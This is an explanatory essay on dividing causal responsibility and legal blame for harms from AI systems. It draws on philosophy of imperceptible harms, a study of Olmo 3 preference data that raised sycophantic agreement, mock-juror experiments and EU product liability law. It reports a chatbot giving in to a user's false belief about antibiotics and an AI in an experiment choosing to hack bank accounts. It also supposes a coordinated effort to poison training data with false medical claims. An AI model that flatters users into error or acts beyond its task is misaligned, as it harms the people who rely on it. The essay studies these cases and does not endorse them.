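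Even at the largest scale, investigators can still trace some outputs, such as the near-identical copies of training images that commercial image models produce about once in a million times. Similarly, a chatbot's false claim might be traceable if it repeats an unusual error from a single document, but not if it repeats a common myth.

### A defence against copyright claims

To prove copyright infringement, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability seems to refute access, which would let companies get around copyright protection by collecting enough data. They cite *NEC v. Intel*, a 1980s case about microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Engineers who had not seen Intel's microcode wrote their own version for NEC, which used it as evidence that similarities between the two companies' products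 came from the hardware rather than copying.

A model trained without one artist's work could serve as similar evidence if it produces the same picture. But each of the 744 reduced models was still trained on the other 743 artists' work, so it would be evidence against only the artist whose work was removed. The released model did learn from that artist's work, so the evidence is relevant to whether a resemblance came from copying, not to whether the model had access. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that reliable attribution could have distinguished copying from coincidence, and that courts will now need other methods.

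Gifford thinks companies should adopt the technique to show that their outputs do not derive from particular people or works. A company could keep generating pictures until it found one with a small enough radius. Melcher objects that this lets companies use scale as a legal defense and present untraceable outputs as compliance. Dai himself finds it ironic that, if training on people's work is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Yavuz notes that a company could still be liable for the training itself.

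As with the image model, a rule that cleared every contributor whose removal changes nothing could clear everyone who contributed to a deceptive output. A developer could protect all its suppliers of bad advice from blame by buying from so many that removing any one of them would not change the output.

Melcher recommends that companies record what they take and license before training, because nobody can recover this from the finished model. He also advises creators to argue that generated images have damaged their market, which does not require tracing any picture. US judges disagree about that argument. Judge Alsup rejected it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that such damage will often decide these cases, but he ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not provided evidence of it.

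## Neutral examples that together teach a model to mislead: imperceptible contributions

Removing one artist's work hardly changed the generated images because other artists' work could replace it. A contribution can also seem to make no difference because its effect is too small to notice. Philosophers have argued about such contributions since the 1970s.

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, Jonathan Glover imagines a village where 100 unarmed people are eating lunch. A hundred hungry bandits arrive with guns, and each takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits want to do it again but doubt that it is right. Each bowl contains 100 beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. One bean makes no noticeable difference to a meal. The villagers still lose their whole lunch, but the bandits leave "pleased to have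 done no harm" (original English quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

Glover answers them with a principle of divisibility. When a harm is a matter of degree, an act with an unnoticeable effect counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. If 100 such acts make a noticeable difference, each does a hundredth of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, calculates each bandit's share as 100 beans, or one villager's lunch. The principle also covers an electricity shortage in which one person's heater leaves the whole community without power for a hundredth of a second longer, though Glover is inclined to think that using the heater does no harm if so few others do the same that nobody notices. It does not cover elections, where a candidate either wins or loses and a surplus vote changes nothing.

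Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tells a similar story about a thousand torturers who have one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any one turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and he thinks each acts just as wrongly as under the old method. He concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

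### Nothing to find in the data

A real example is the preference training of Olmo 3, which raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%. Blank and colleagues searched the roughly 260,000 preference pairs for any that had taught the model to give in to users and found none.

A pair that showed this behaviour directly would need a conversation in which the user objects to an earlier answer. Only about 10,000 pairs, or 4%, contain more than one exchange. A search of these for words such as "wrong" and "again" produced 2,453 candidates, including false matches such as song titles containing "again". A stricter search left 257, and a language model classified only 11 of them as involving a factual correction. In these, the user typically asked the model to add something it had missed, and both answers did so. A model did not abandon a correct answer in any of the 11.

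The model might still have learned a general habit of agreeing with people. To check this, the team had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate how much each answer agreed with the user's opinion, without telling it which answer was preferred. About 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones showed agreement. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. Someone who read these pairs would expect them to teach a model to correct mistaken users.

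Attribution methods did not help either. The probe method that had greatly reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 barely affected sycophancy here, even when the team removed the 60,000 pairs it ranked highest. The team also tried logit-linear selection, which instructs a model to yield to social pressure and measures how much more likely the instruction makes the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs written by the two Qwen models produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs from the same models. The difference was still less than three points with the training settings that the method's inventors recommend. The method did find effective pairs in an older data set, so it can work when some pairs carry more of the signal than others.

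The number of pairs mattered much more than which ones the team chose. The table shows the results of training the model on random samples of the Qwen pairs. With 11 objections to each of 1,000 answers, the test produces 11,000 replies, so one percentage point is 110 replies.

| Qwen pairs used | Sycophancy rate | Extra wrong replies per 1,000 pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | |
| 10,000 | 14.3% | 20 |
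| 50,000 | 27.3% | 36 |
| 75,000 | 31.1% | 17 |
| 100,000 | 33.0% | 8 |
| All (about 125,000) | 38.1% | 22 |

The last column is only a rough guide. Each rate has a margin of error of up to about a point and comes from a single training run. If we use the 35% that the paper's text gives for all the Qwen pairs, the last figure falls from 22 to 9.

Matching the model trained on the full data set took about 75,000 pairs. Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of the data without reducing sycophancy, but that depends on which pairs the developer removes. Keeping only 75,000 Qwen pairs should preserve the effect, but a random 30% of the full data set would contain only about 37,500 Qwen pairs. The table suggests that these would produce a rate below 27% by themselves, and the team did not test how much the other pairs would add.

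The same figures help explain why removing 60,000 pairs achieved so little. Even if all 60,000 had been Qwen pairs, about 65,000 would have remained, enough to produce most of the rise. The failure is good evidence that no small group of pairs was responsible, but it does not show that every pair contributed equally.

### A hundredth of a reply

If we divide the 20-point rise equally among 260,000 pairs, each accounts for about 0.00008 points. In the test, the rise amounts to 2,200 extra wrong replies, so each pair accounts for less than a hundredth of one reply.

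Equal division is too simple, because the Shapley calculation attributes about 17 of the 20 points to the Qwen pairs and only 3 to the GPT-judged ones. Each Qwen pair then accounts for about 0.015 of a reply and each GPT-judged pair for about 0.003.

Suppose a woman called Rosa asked a chatbot how to keep basil fresh, and her question became the prompt in one of the Qwen pairs. Nobody could detect her contribution by running the test, because the margin of error is about 110 replies, more than 7,000 times her share.

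Her share amounts to more false answers when the model has many users. If a million people object to a correct answer, a 17-point rise means 170,000 extra false answers, or about 1.4 for each of the 125,000 Qwen pairs. This assumes that users object in ways similar to those in the test. Parfit makes the same kind of calculation about voting. The chance of deciding a US presidential election may be one in a hundred million, but the result affects so many people that the expected benefit of one vote can exceed the trouble of casting it.

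It would be strange to tell Rosa that she had misled 1.4 people, or even one, by asking about basil. Philosophers responding to the Harmless Torturers disagree about whether a contribution like hers counts at all.

### A small chance of tipping an answer

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that an act that seems to make no difference often has a small chance of making a large one. His example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher. The butcher orders another crate of 25 only after selling about 25, so a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher replaced each chicken individually.

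This fits the chatbot well. Blank and colleagues turned off the random choice of words in their test, so the model always gave its highest-scoring answer. A tiny change in the scores affects a reply only when two answers are almost tied, so most pairs would change no replies, while a few might change one or more. Rosa's 0.015 of a reply can be read as an average over these possibilities. When a chatbot chooses its words at random, her pair might instead make a false answer very slightly more likely in each conversation.

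Kagan goes further and argues that some torturer must make a difference that the victim can feel. Suppose we ask the victim after each turn of the switch whether he is in pain. He says "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so at some point his answer must change. If two neighbouring states felt exactly alike, Kagan argues, he would have to give the same answer in both.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, questions how far we can rely on finding a difference of this kind. In an earlier reply to Kagan, she objected that he dismisses the puzzle too quickly. "In pain" is vague, like "heap", so a victim might change his answer from one state to the next without being able to feel any difference between them. This dispute matters less for the chatbot, because whether it says that antibiotics cure influenza does not depend on what anyone can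 feel.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues against the appeal to expected consequences more generally. One difficulty is that an act's expected effect can be much smaller than the average effect of all such acts. If a butcher always orders the same number of chickens and throws away what he doesn't sell, one purchase has almost no chance of changing anything.

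Training data can work the same way. Suppose the developer wanted 125,000 Qwen pairs. If Rosa had never asked about basil, the developer would probably have used someone else's question. The same two Qwen models would have answered it, and the chatbot would have become just as sycophantic. The expected effect of Rosa's question would then be close to zero, even though the average effect of a Qwen pair is not.

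Expected effects also depend on what a person knows. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knows the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens does no expected harm by buying the 67th, because the butcher will order two crates either way. This makes expected effects awkward for dividing blame afterwards. A contributor might have had a small chance of causing harm when she acted, but an investigator who retrained the model without her pair might find that no replies changed.

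These effects also don't necessarily add up to the whole harm. Between 75,000 and 100,000 Qwen pairs, each extra thousand produced about 8 more wrong replies. If we credited all 100,000 pairs at that rate, we would account for only about 840 of the 2,255 extra wrong replies. Shapley values do add up to the whole, and they give interchangeable pairs equal shares, as Glover's principle does.

Kagan rejects equal shares because they have no particular connection with what any one act did. In Parfit's example of this problem, four people standing on a platform are enough to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If I join as a fifth, my equal share of the lives saved is 20, but the others would have saved all the miners without me, and I could have saved ten people elsewhere. I would be wrong to join them on the grounds that 20 is more than ten. The example shows that equal shares can be a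 bad guide to what to do, but it leaves open whether a court should use them to divide compensation after a harm.

### What the group did together

Parfit believes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. He imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand thirsty men. Once the cart holds 100 pints, no man would notice the effect of one more. If an unnoticeable improvement were no improvement, each extra pint would leave the men's thirst at least as bad as before, and so would all 900 together. But those 900 pints raise each man's share from a tenth of a pint to a whole pint, which obviously relieves his thirst better.

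If he is right, each Harmless Torturer causes a thousandth of the suffering of each of a thousand victims, which adds up to as much as each torturer used to inflict on one victim. This gives each torturer a share of the harm, much as Glover's principle does. The idea is less controversial for a chatbot, because a false answer can clearly become more likely by an amount nobody would notice.

Parfit nevertheless prefers to explain the wrong by what the torturers do together. One of his reasons is a case in which a lone torturer turns each switch once, on victims who are already in pain from natural causes. Many people think this torturer does nothing wrong, although his act has the same effect as it would if the others were there. Those people can still condemn the thousand torturers, because each knowingly belongs to a group that causes great suffering.

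Parfit defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes bystanders. When two people shoot a man and either shot would have killed him, he would have survived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently. Astaire is not one of the killers, though, because the man would also have survived if the two shooters alone had acted differently.

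Many different groups of training pairs can fit the definition. If the full effect required at least 75,000 of the 125,000 Qwen pairs, removing any 50,001 of them would prevent it. There are a vast number of groups of that size, and every pair belongs to many of them. The same difficulty arises in Parfit's lift example when five people stand on the platform and four would have been enough.

In such cases, he considers what people knew or had reason to believe. Suppose the water cart can hold only a thousand pints. The first thousand people should pour in their water if they have no reason to expect anyone else to come. A latecomer who sees that the cart is full has no reason to add another pint.

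For the same reason, Rosa did nothing wrong under Parfit's principle for the torturers. The principle applies only if each person knows what the group is doing and believes that enough others will take part, and Rosa knew nothing about the training. The torturers meet both conditions, so they are fully in the wrong, however many of them there are.

### Helping and taking part

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that a contribution can matter even if it makes no difference. She describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, while accepting that it almost certainly won't decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter has understood something important. On her account, an act can help to bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that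 way.

She distinguishes open cases from closed ones. In her version of Parfit's example, 10,000 people can each add a pint to the cart, and the men's relief depends on how many do. That is an open case, so a pint can help. If Bill Gates has set up a machine that will fill the cart whatever anyone does, the case is closed and adding a pint doesn't help.

Whether Rosa helped make the chatbot sycophantic therefore depends on the developer's supply of prompts. If the developer was short of them and might have stopped at 10,000 pairs, her question may have helped. If it had millions of prompts and had already decided to use 125,000, her question was superfluous. Rosa could not have known which was true. This is a problem if we use the account to assess blame, but Nefsky designed it to explain what reasons people have when deciding how to act.

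In *What is the point of helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we cannot make a difference, it is not the one Nefsky identifies.

Chris Kutz's 2000 book *Complicity* bases responsibility on participation instead. As Nefsky explains his view, people take part in a collective action if they act intending to do their part in a joint project. They then share authorship of the result and can say, "We did it." A torturer who presses his button as his part of the day's work is a participant, but Rosa is not, because she only wanted to keep her basil fresh.

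Nefsky objects that this does not explain why anyone should contribute. If one pint is useless, it is hard to see why pouring it into the cart counts as doing my part in relieving thirst. If it counts because it expresses concern for the men, I could express the same concern by holding up a supportive banner and keep the water. These objections have less force when we are judging people who have already joined a harmful project, since a torturer who meant to do his part can hardly defend himself by saying that it was useless.

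Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren drop the requirement of intention. On their view, people participate in an outcome if they add to whatever it depends on, such as the amount of water in the cart, and if the outcome occurs because enough others do so too. Rosa would then have participated in making the chatbot sycophantic, because her question added one to the number of Qwen pairs.

In Nefsky's counterexample, two villains open the locks of a canal to drown a man who is standing in it and cannot swim. You jump in to save him, and your body raises the water by a harmless amount. On this view, you are participating in the attempt to drown him, which seems clearly wrong. If a rescuer who knows she is raising the water is not a participant, it is hard to see why Rosa should be.

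Their view also makes participation all or nothing. A company that supplied 10,000 prompts would participate no more than Rosa did. Nefsky agrees that participation sometimes works this way, since someone who stretches out over two seats at a concert is not taking part in it twice as much. Wieland later allowed the strength of our reasons to vary with the likelihood that the group will cause harm, but not with the size of the contribution.

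The table shows what each answer implies for Rosa. Only the first three put a number on her contribution.

| Answer | What it implies for Rosa's pair | Share or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Glover's principle of divisibility | An equal fraction of the rise | Share |
| Parfit's imperceptible harms | A tiny increase in many users' risk of a false answer | Share |
| Kagan's expected difference | A small chance of tipping a reply, or almost none if another prompt would have replaced hers | Share, but the shares may not add up |
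| Parfit's appeal to the group | She did no wrong, because she did not know | Verdict |
| Nefsky's account of helping | She helped only if the outcome was still open | Verdict |
| Kutz's participatory intention | She did not take part | Verdict |
| Wieland and van Oeveren's participation | She took part | Verdict |

### People who know and people who do not

Some contributors to training data resemble the torturers much more than Rosa does. Suppose 10,000 people agree to each post a web page saying that antibiotics cure influenza, so that chatbots will learn the claim. No single page makes a noticeable difference, but a chatbot trained on all of them misleads its users. Every member of the group acts wrongly under Parfit's principle, and all of them are participants on Kutz's view.

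If a court awards $1 million in compensation and divides it equally among 10,000 contributors, each owes $100. That is a sensible way to divide the compensation, but it doesn't follow that each did only $100 worth of wrong. Parfit would say that each acted very wrongly despite having a small share, because each knowingly joined a group that did great harm.

The users whose thumbs-up clicks fed into the sycophantic GPT-4o update fall somewhere between these people and Rosa. A click on a flattering answer pushes a model towards flattery, whereas a question about basil has no obvious connection with sycophancy. But users who clicked because an answer was pleasant had no reason to think they were taking part in a joint project to mislead people.

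Olmo's contributors had even less chance than the torturers of finding out what their contributions did together. A torturer could watch the victims, but someone who checked all 260,000 pairs for sycophancy would have seen nothing wrong. Blank and colleagues found the effect only by training models and testing them. A developer who has read their paper and now pairs a highly sycophantic preferred teacher with a much less sycophantic rejected one is in a different position, because that developer knows what such pairs can do together.

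### The choice of teachers

In Parfit's story, a thousand people press the buttons. For the Qwen pairs, one team chose the two models that wrote all the answers and decided which model's answers to prefer. That is closer to the torturers' old method, in which one torturer turned a switch a thousand times. We can easily explain why that torturer acted wrongly, because we can add up everything he did to his victim.

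Each of the 125,000 pairs had an imperceptible effect, but the single decision about which teacher played which role had a very large one, since swapping the roles almost eliminated the sycophancy. The team could also have used teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, as Blank and colleagues recommend, for example by relying on GPT-judged pairs. It is therefore natural to assign causal responsibility, and perhaps blame, to the choice of teachers rather than to the pairs.

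The number of pairs mattered as well as the choice of teachers. With 10,000 pairs from the same two models, the rate rose by less than 2 points, so whoever decided to use 125,000 pairs also made a large difference. So did whoever chose the training objective. Each decision's effect depended on the others, so we still need a rule for dividing the rise among them.

The engineer who chose the teachers might also say that somebody else would have chosen the same ones. Other researchers had already published the method of pairing a strong model with a weak one, and a colleague could easily have proposed it. Glover discusses a scientist who uses this excuse to take a job developing chemical weapons. He replies that refusing can have other good effects, such as making colleagues less willing to do the work, but admits that these effects will not always defeat the excuse. The NESS test gives a firmer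 answer about causation, since the choice that actually produced the pairs was a cause even if a colleague would have made the same one.

A more serious objection to blaming the engineer is that a large effect may be just as hard to foresee as a small one. When the team chose the teachers, nothing in the answers showed that the pairing would make the model give in to mistaken users, so the engineer may have known no more about the result than Rosa did. But the developer, unlike Rosa, could measure sycophancy before and after preference training. If the developer deserves blame, the better reason is that it should have checked for this problem and fixed it before releasing the model.

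Finding one decision that made a large difference does not clear everyone else either. In Glover's story, one bandit talks the others out of their doubts, and without him there might have been no second raid. The other 99 are still to blame, because they knew they were taking the villagers' lunch. A data vendor that sold the prompts for the Qwen pairs, knowing what the pairs would do, could not escape blame by pointing to the engineer who chose the teachers. Rosa is blameless because she did not know about the training and had no control over it. She would be blameless even if nobody could identify the decision that made the chatbot sycophantic.

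## Four companies and one deceived user: from causal share to blame

The four-company chain in Martin Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* ends with a user who harms somebody. Suppose instead that the user is the victim. The chatbot correctly tells her that antibiotics don't treat influenza, but when she objects, it agrees with her. She takes some old antibiotics and has a severe allergic reaction, which costs her $100,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

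Suppose also that somebody has solved every problem of measurement. The chatbot gives way to 22% of objections like hers, but it would have given way to only 2% if all four companies had made better choices. The rise of 20 points divides as follows:

- Base-model maker: 8 points (40%), from its choice of training objective.
- Fine-tuner: 7 points (35%), because it did not test for sycophantic agreement and correct it.
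- Deployer: 4 points (20%), from an instruction never to argue with customers.
- Data supplier: 1 point (5%), because it skipped the medical check on its last batch of answers.

### Blame in proportion

The simplest next step is to divide the blame in the same proportions. This has some appeal because the shares cover the whole rise, companies that contributed equally get equal blame, and nobody has to find out what anyone was thinking.

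But suppose the base-model maker used a standard objective before anyone knew it could have this effect, while the data supplier had promised that doctors would check every answer and dropped the check to save money. The data supplier was then the most negligent of the four companies, although it contributed least to the deception. Dividing blame by causal share would still give the base-model maker eight times as much blame as the data supplier.

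Sartorio and Demirtas both give reasons to reject proportional blame. If causation has no degrees, as Sartorio argues, there is nothing for blame to be proportional to. Demirtas's point that praise need not follow causal contribution is the stronger objection here, because it holds even when everyone agrees on the causal shares.

A defender of proportionality could multiply each company's causal share by a score for fault. Suppose the data supplier scores 10, the fine-tuner and the deployer 2 each, and the base-model maker 0. The fine-tuner then gets 44% of the blame, the data supplier 31% and the deployer 25%. The fine-tuner, which was mildly careless, still gets more blame than the data supplier, which broke a promise about safety, because the fine-tuner's carelessness had a larger effect. The result is a poor guide to how badly each company behaved, though it may be a sensible way to divide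 a bill.

### What a contributor believed

Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame" that depends on what a contributor believed before acting. This degree of blame is the average of the contributor's degree of responsibility in each situation it thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave each one.

Suppose Alder, one of the two suppliers of bad advice, thought its file had a 50% chance of being harmless, a 25% chance of corrupting the chatbot when no other file could, and a 25% chance of corrupting it when Birch's file would also be enough. Alder's degree of responsibility in these situations would be 0, 1 and 1/2, so its degree of blame is (0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 1/2) = 0.375.

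Their best-known example is a firing squad. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of blame would have been 0, even though he fired the fatal shot.

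If blame depends only on what a company believed, a company could reduce its blame by never testing its products. Chockler and Halpern therefore also consider what someone should have known. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug with well-documented dangers for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor actually believed, but high relative to what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and measuring the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so a court has to choose between them.

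Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, though they think moral judgements need both. Beckers's 2023 definition includes the alternative actions. He designed it for decisions by AI systems, but it applies to anyone who chooses between actions. An agent is responsible for an outcome if its action was a cause under the counterfactual NESS definition and it believed it had a better option. An option is better if it makes the outcome less likely, or if it leaves the outcome equally likely but makes the agent less likely to be a cause.

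Braham and van Hees, as Beckers restates them, consider only the chance of *being a cause*. Beckers objects with a case in which two assassins each control a switch on a bomb. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch, which would set off the bomb. The second turns on his own switch, making an explosion certain. The first leaves his switch off, and the bomb explodes.

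The switches are wired so that, if the first is on, leaving the second off activates an extra detonator, so doing nothing would also count as a cause. The second assassin therefore had a 40% chance of being a cause if he turned on his switch and a 60% chance if he did not. He turned it on, which gave him the lower chance, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's definition. He is responsible under Beckers's definition, because he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

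The chance of being a cause still matters when the outcome is certain. If Alder and Birch each knew that the other's file was enough to cause the deception, neither thought it was making the deception more likely. Under a definition based only on the likelihood of the outcome, as in work by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, nobody would be responsible. Under Beckers's definition, both suppliers are responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause without making the deception more likely.

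### The four companies' expectations

Beckers turns this definition into a score. Its main part is the probability of the outcome given what the agent did, minus the lowest probability the agent could have achieved, both by the agent's own estimate. Another part, whose weight Beckers leaves open, adds any increase in the agent's chance of being a cause. The table leaves that part out, assumes that every company's choice was a cause of the false answer, and gives each company one alternative.

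| Company | Causal share | False answers it expected | False answers it expected with the alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | 5% | 12% | 4% (check the answers) | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuner | 35% | 5% | 3% (test and correct) | 0.02 |
| Deployer | 20% | 6% | 5% (drop the instruction) | 0.01 |
| Base-model maker | 40% | 3% | 3% (use another objective) | 0 |

The data supplier has the smallest causal share but bears the most blame. The base-model maker has the largest causal share but is not responsible, because it saw no connection between its objective and false answers.

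These results depend heavily on the list of alternatives. If the deployer could also have blocked medical questions, and expected that doing so would prevent every such answer, its score would rise from 0.01 to 0.06. The results also depend on whose beliefs we use. If the base-model maker should have known the true effect of its objective, it would score 0.08, the same as the data supplier.

The score also has a problem when an agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose the data supplier had known that its unchecked batch would add only one point. Its score would be 0.01, although it would have broken the same promise for the same reason. Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on how good or bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. His score therefore measures how much worse an agent thought it was making things, so anyone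 judging the data supplier would have to consider the broken promise separately.

### How people judge

Courts do not calculate such scores and often rely on ordinary judgements about causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on these judgements with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. The 50 people in the first experiment gave the AI an average of 80 as a cause and 78 for blame, compared with 42 and 45 for the user.

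When the user had asked for the hacking, the order reversed. The user averaged 82 as a cause and 87 for blame, while the AI averaged 62 and 47. People seem to hold whoever chose the harmful means most responsible, even if somebody else used them.

Another experiment added the AI's developer. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, and their ratings of the user fell while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They judged a developer that had ignored worrying test results about as harshly as one that had never run the tests. This suggests that people hold developers responsible for what they should have known, although the user's conduct also differed between the two stories.

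Carro and Lagnado also described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, this lowered the user's average rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could rate the extra part without lowering the user's rating. Splitting a contributor changes people's judgements as well as formal measures, so a company might benefit from presenting its product as several components.

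In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American mock jurors divide fault among a victim, a user, a deployer and an AI system. Each juror judged two of four stories, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. The team then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

When the AI was taken off the list, some of its fault moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. This is partly arithmetic, because every remaining party's share rises if their proportions stay the same. But in 27% of the answers, the victim or user gained more than that. One juror began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. Without the AI, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's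 to 45%.

The deceived user might also share the blame. In one story, a chatbot's weight-loss plan harmed a man with kidney problems, and the jurors assigned him 64% of the fault on average. One juror pointed out that he had ignored a warning to see a doctor.

The experiment also suggests that jurors can judge who was more at fault much more reliably than by how much, which is a reason to distrust precise percentages. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When one party had a greater duty and ability to prevent the harm than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time. When the two were alike in these respects, jurors gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

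### Who pays the user

Under joint and several liability, a court can compensate the user before it settles the companies' shares. She can collect the whole $100,000 from any company liable for her injury, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each company owes her only its own share.

The choice between proportionate and joint liability matters most when a company cannot pay. Suppose a jury sets damages at $100,000 and finds the data supplier 60% at fault, the fine-tuner 30% and the deployer 10%, and the data supplier is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the user gets $40,000. Under joint liability, she gets the full amount, and the two solvent companies share the missing $60,000. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a California court divided such a shortfall in proportion to the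 solvent parties' fault, rejecting an equal split, so shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. By the same method, the fine-tuner would pay $75,000 in total and the deployer $25,000.

In *Partial Liability* (2017), Kaiserman defends a form of proportionate liability based on causal shares rather than shares of fault. He thinks tort law should make wrongdoers repair the losses they cause, so each should pay only to the extent that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. The fine-tuner would owe $35,000 and the deployer $20,000. The base-model maker did nothing wrong and would owe nothing, despite having the largest causal share. With the data supplier bankrupt, the user would recover $55,000.

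Wright gives the classic defence of joint liability in a 1988 article on allocating liability among multiple responsible causes. Each wrongdoer whose conduct caused an indivisible injury is responsible for all of it, as it would be if the other causes had been innocent. The jury's percentages compare the defendants with one another and do not mean that the deployer caused only a tenth of an allergic reaction. Another wrongdoer should bear the bankrupt company's share, rather than the victim.

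Wright's argument is convincing when every defendant was a cause of the injury, but that is hard to prove for a single answer. The data supplier's unchecked batch accounted for one percentage point of the 22% rate of false answers, so it may have made a difference to only one false answer in 22. Joint liability could make the supplier pay for an injury to which its batch contributed nothing.

California's Supreme Court faced similar uncertainty in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a hormone drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify the one that made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it had not made the pills.

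Market share worked as an estimate of probability because the pills were alike. In the chatbot case, two data files of the same size can have very different effects, so sales figures would be a poor estimate and the measured rise in false answers would be a better one. Of every 22 false answers, 20 come from the four companies' choices and 2 would have occurred anyway, so a court that divided damages by probability would award the user about $91,000, of which the data supplier would owe about $4,500.

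US states have different rules for dividing fault. Under a law Colorado passed in 2026, courts divide responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault, but the law covers only discrimination claims about certain automated decisions. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Jurors might then invent a little fault so that a rich company has to pay. When the team told mock jurors about rules that make the payout jump at a certain percentage of fault, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold. That is reassuring, but the participants worked alone and online, while real jurors deliberate together. Joint liability also would not help when blame shifts from the machine to the victim, because that reduces the victim's compensation.

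### The new EU rules

The European Union has chosen joint liability for defective software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products, whether they run on a customer's device or in the cloud. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Liability does not depend on fault, so the user would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that any company was careless. Courts may presume either the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

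Under Article 12, which Nguyen and colleagues quote, companies that are liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. But not all four companies in the chain are necessarily liable:

- **Data supplier.** The directive does not treat information as a product. The company that behaved worst could argue that a file of medical answers is only information.
- **Base-model maker.** Free, open-source software from outside any commercial activity is exempt. If the base model is of this kind, a company that builds it into a commercial product answers for its defects.
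- **Fine-tuner.** An unofficial guide, the *eu product liability directive 101 chart*, explains that whoever substantially alters a product outside its maker's control becomes liable, except for damage from a part the alteration did not affect. Courts will have to decide when fine-tuning counts as a substantial alteration.
- **Deployer.** ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people.

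The deployer might also argue that a false answer is information, not a defect in software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that dangerously wrong advice in a health column, about applying horseradish to the skin, did not make the newspaper a defective product. The user could reply that a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot's tendency to drop correct answers is a property of the software. Her reply seems stronger because the directive expressly covers damage that software causes by running, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

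The directive leaves the division of compensation among liable companies to national rules, as did the European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. A manufacturer's contract with a small software firm that supplied a component can also limit what the manufacturer may recover from that firm. Causal shares might be useful in these disputes between companies, after the user has received her money.

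Her rights also depend on where she lives, because a directive generally has to become national law before one private party can use it against another. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI from 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

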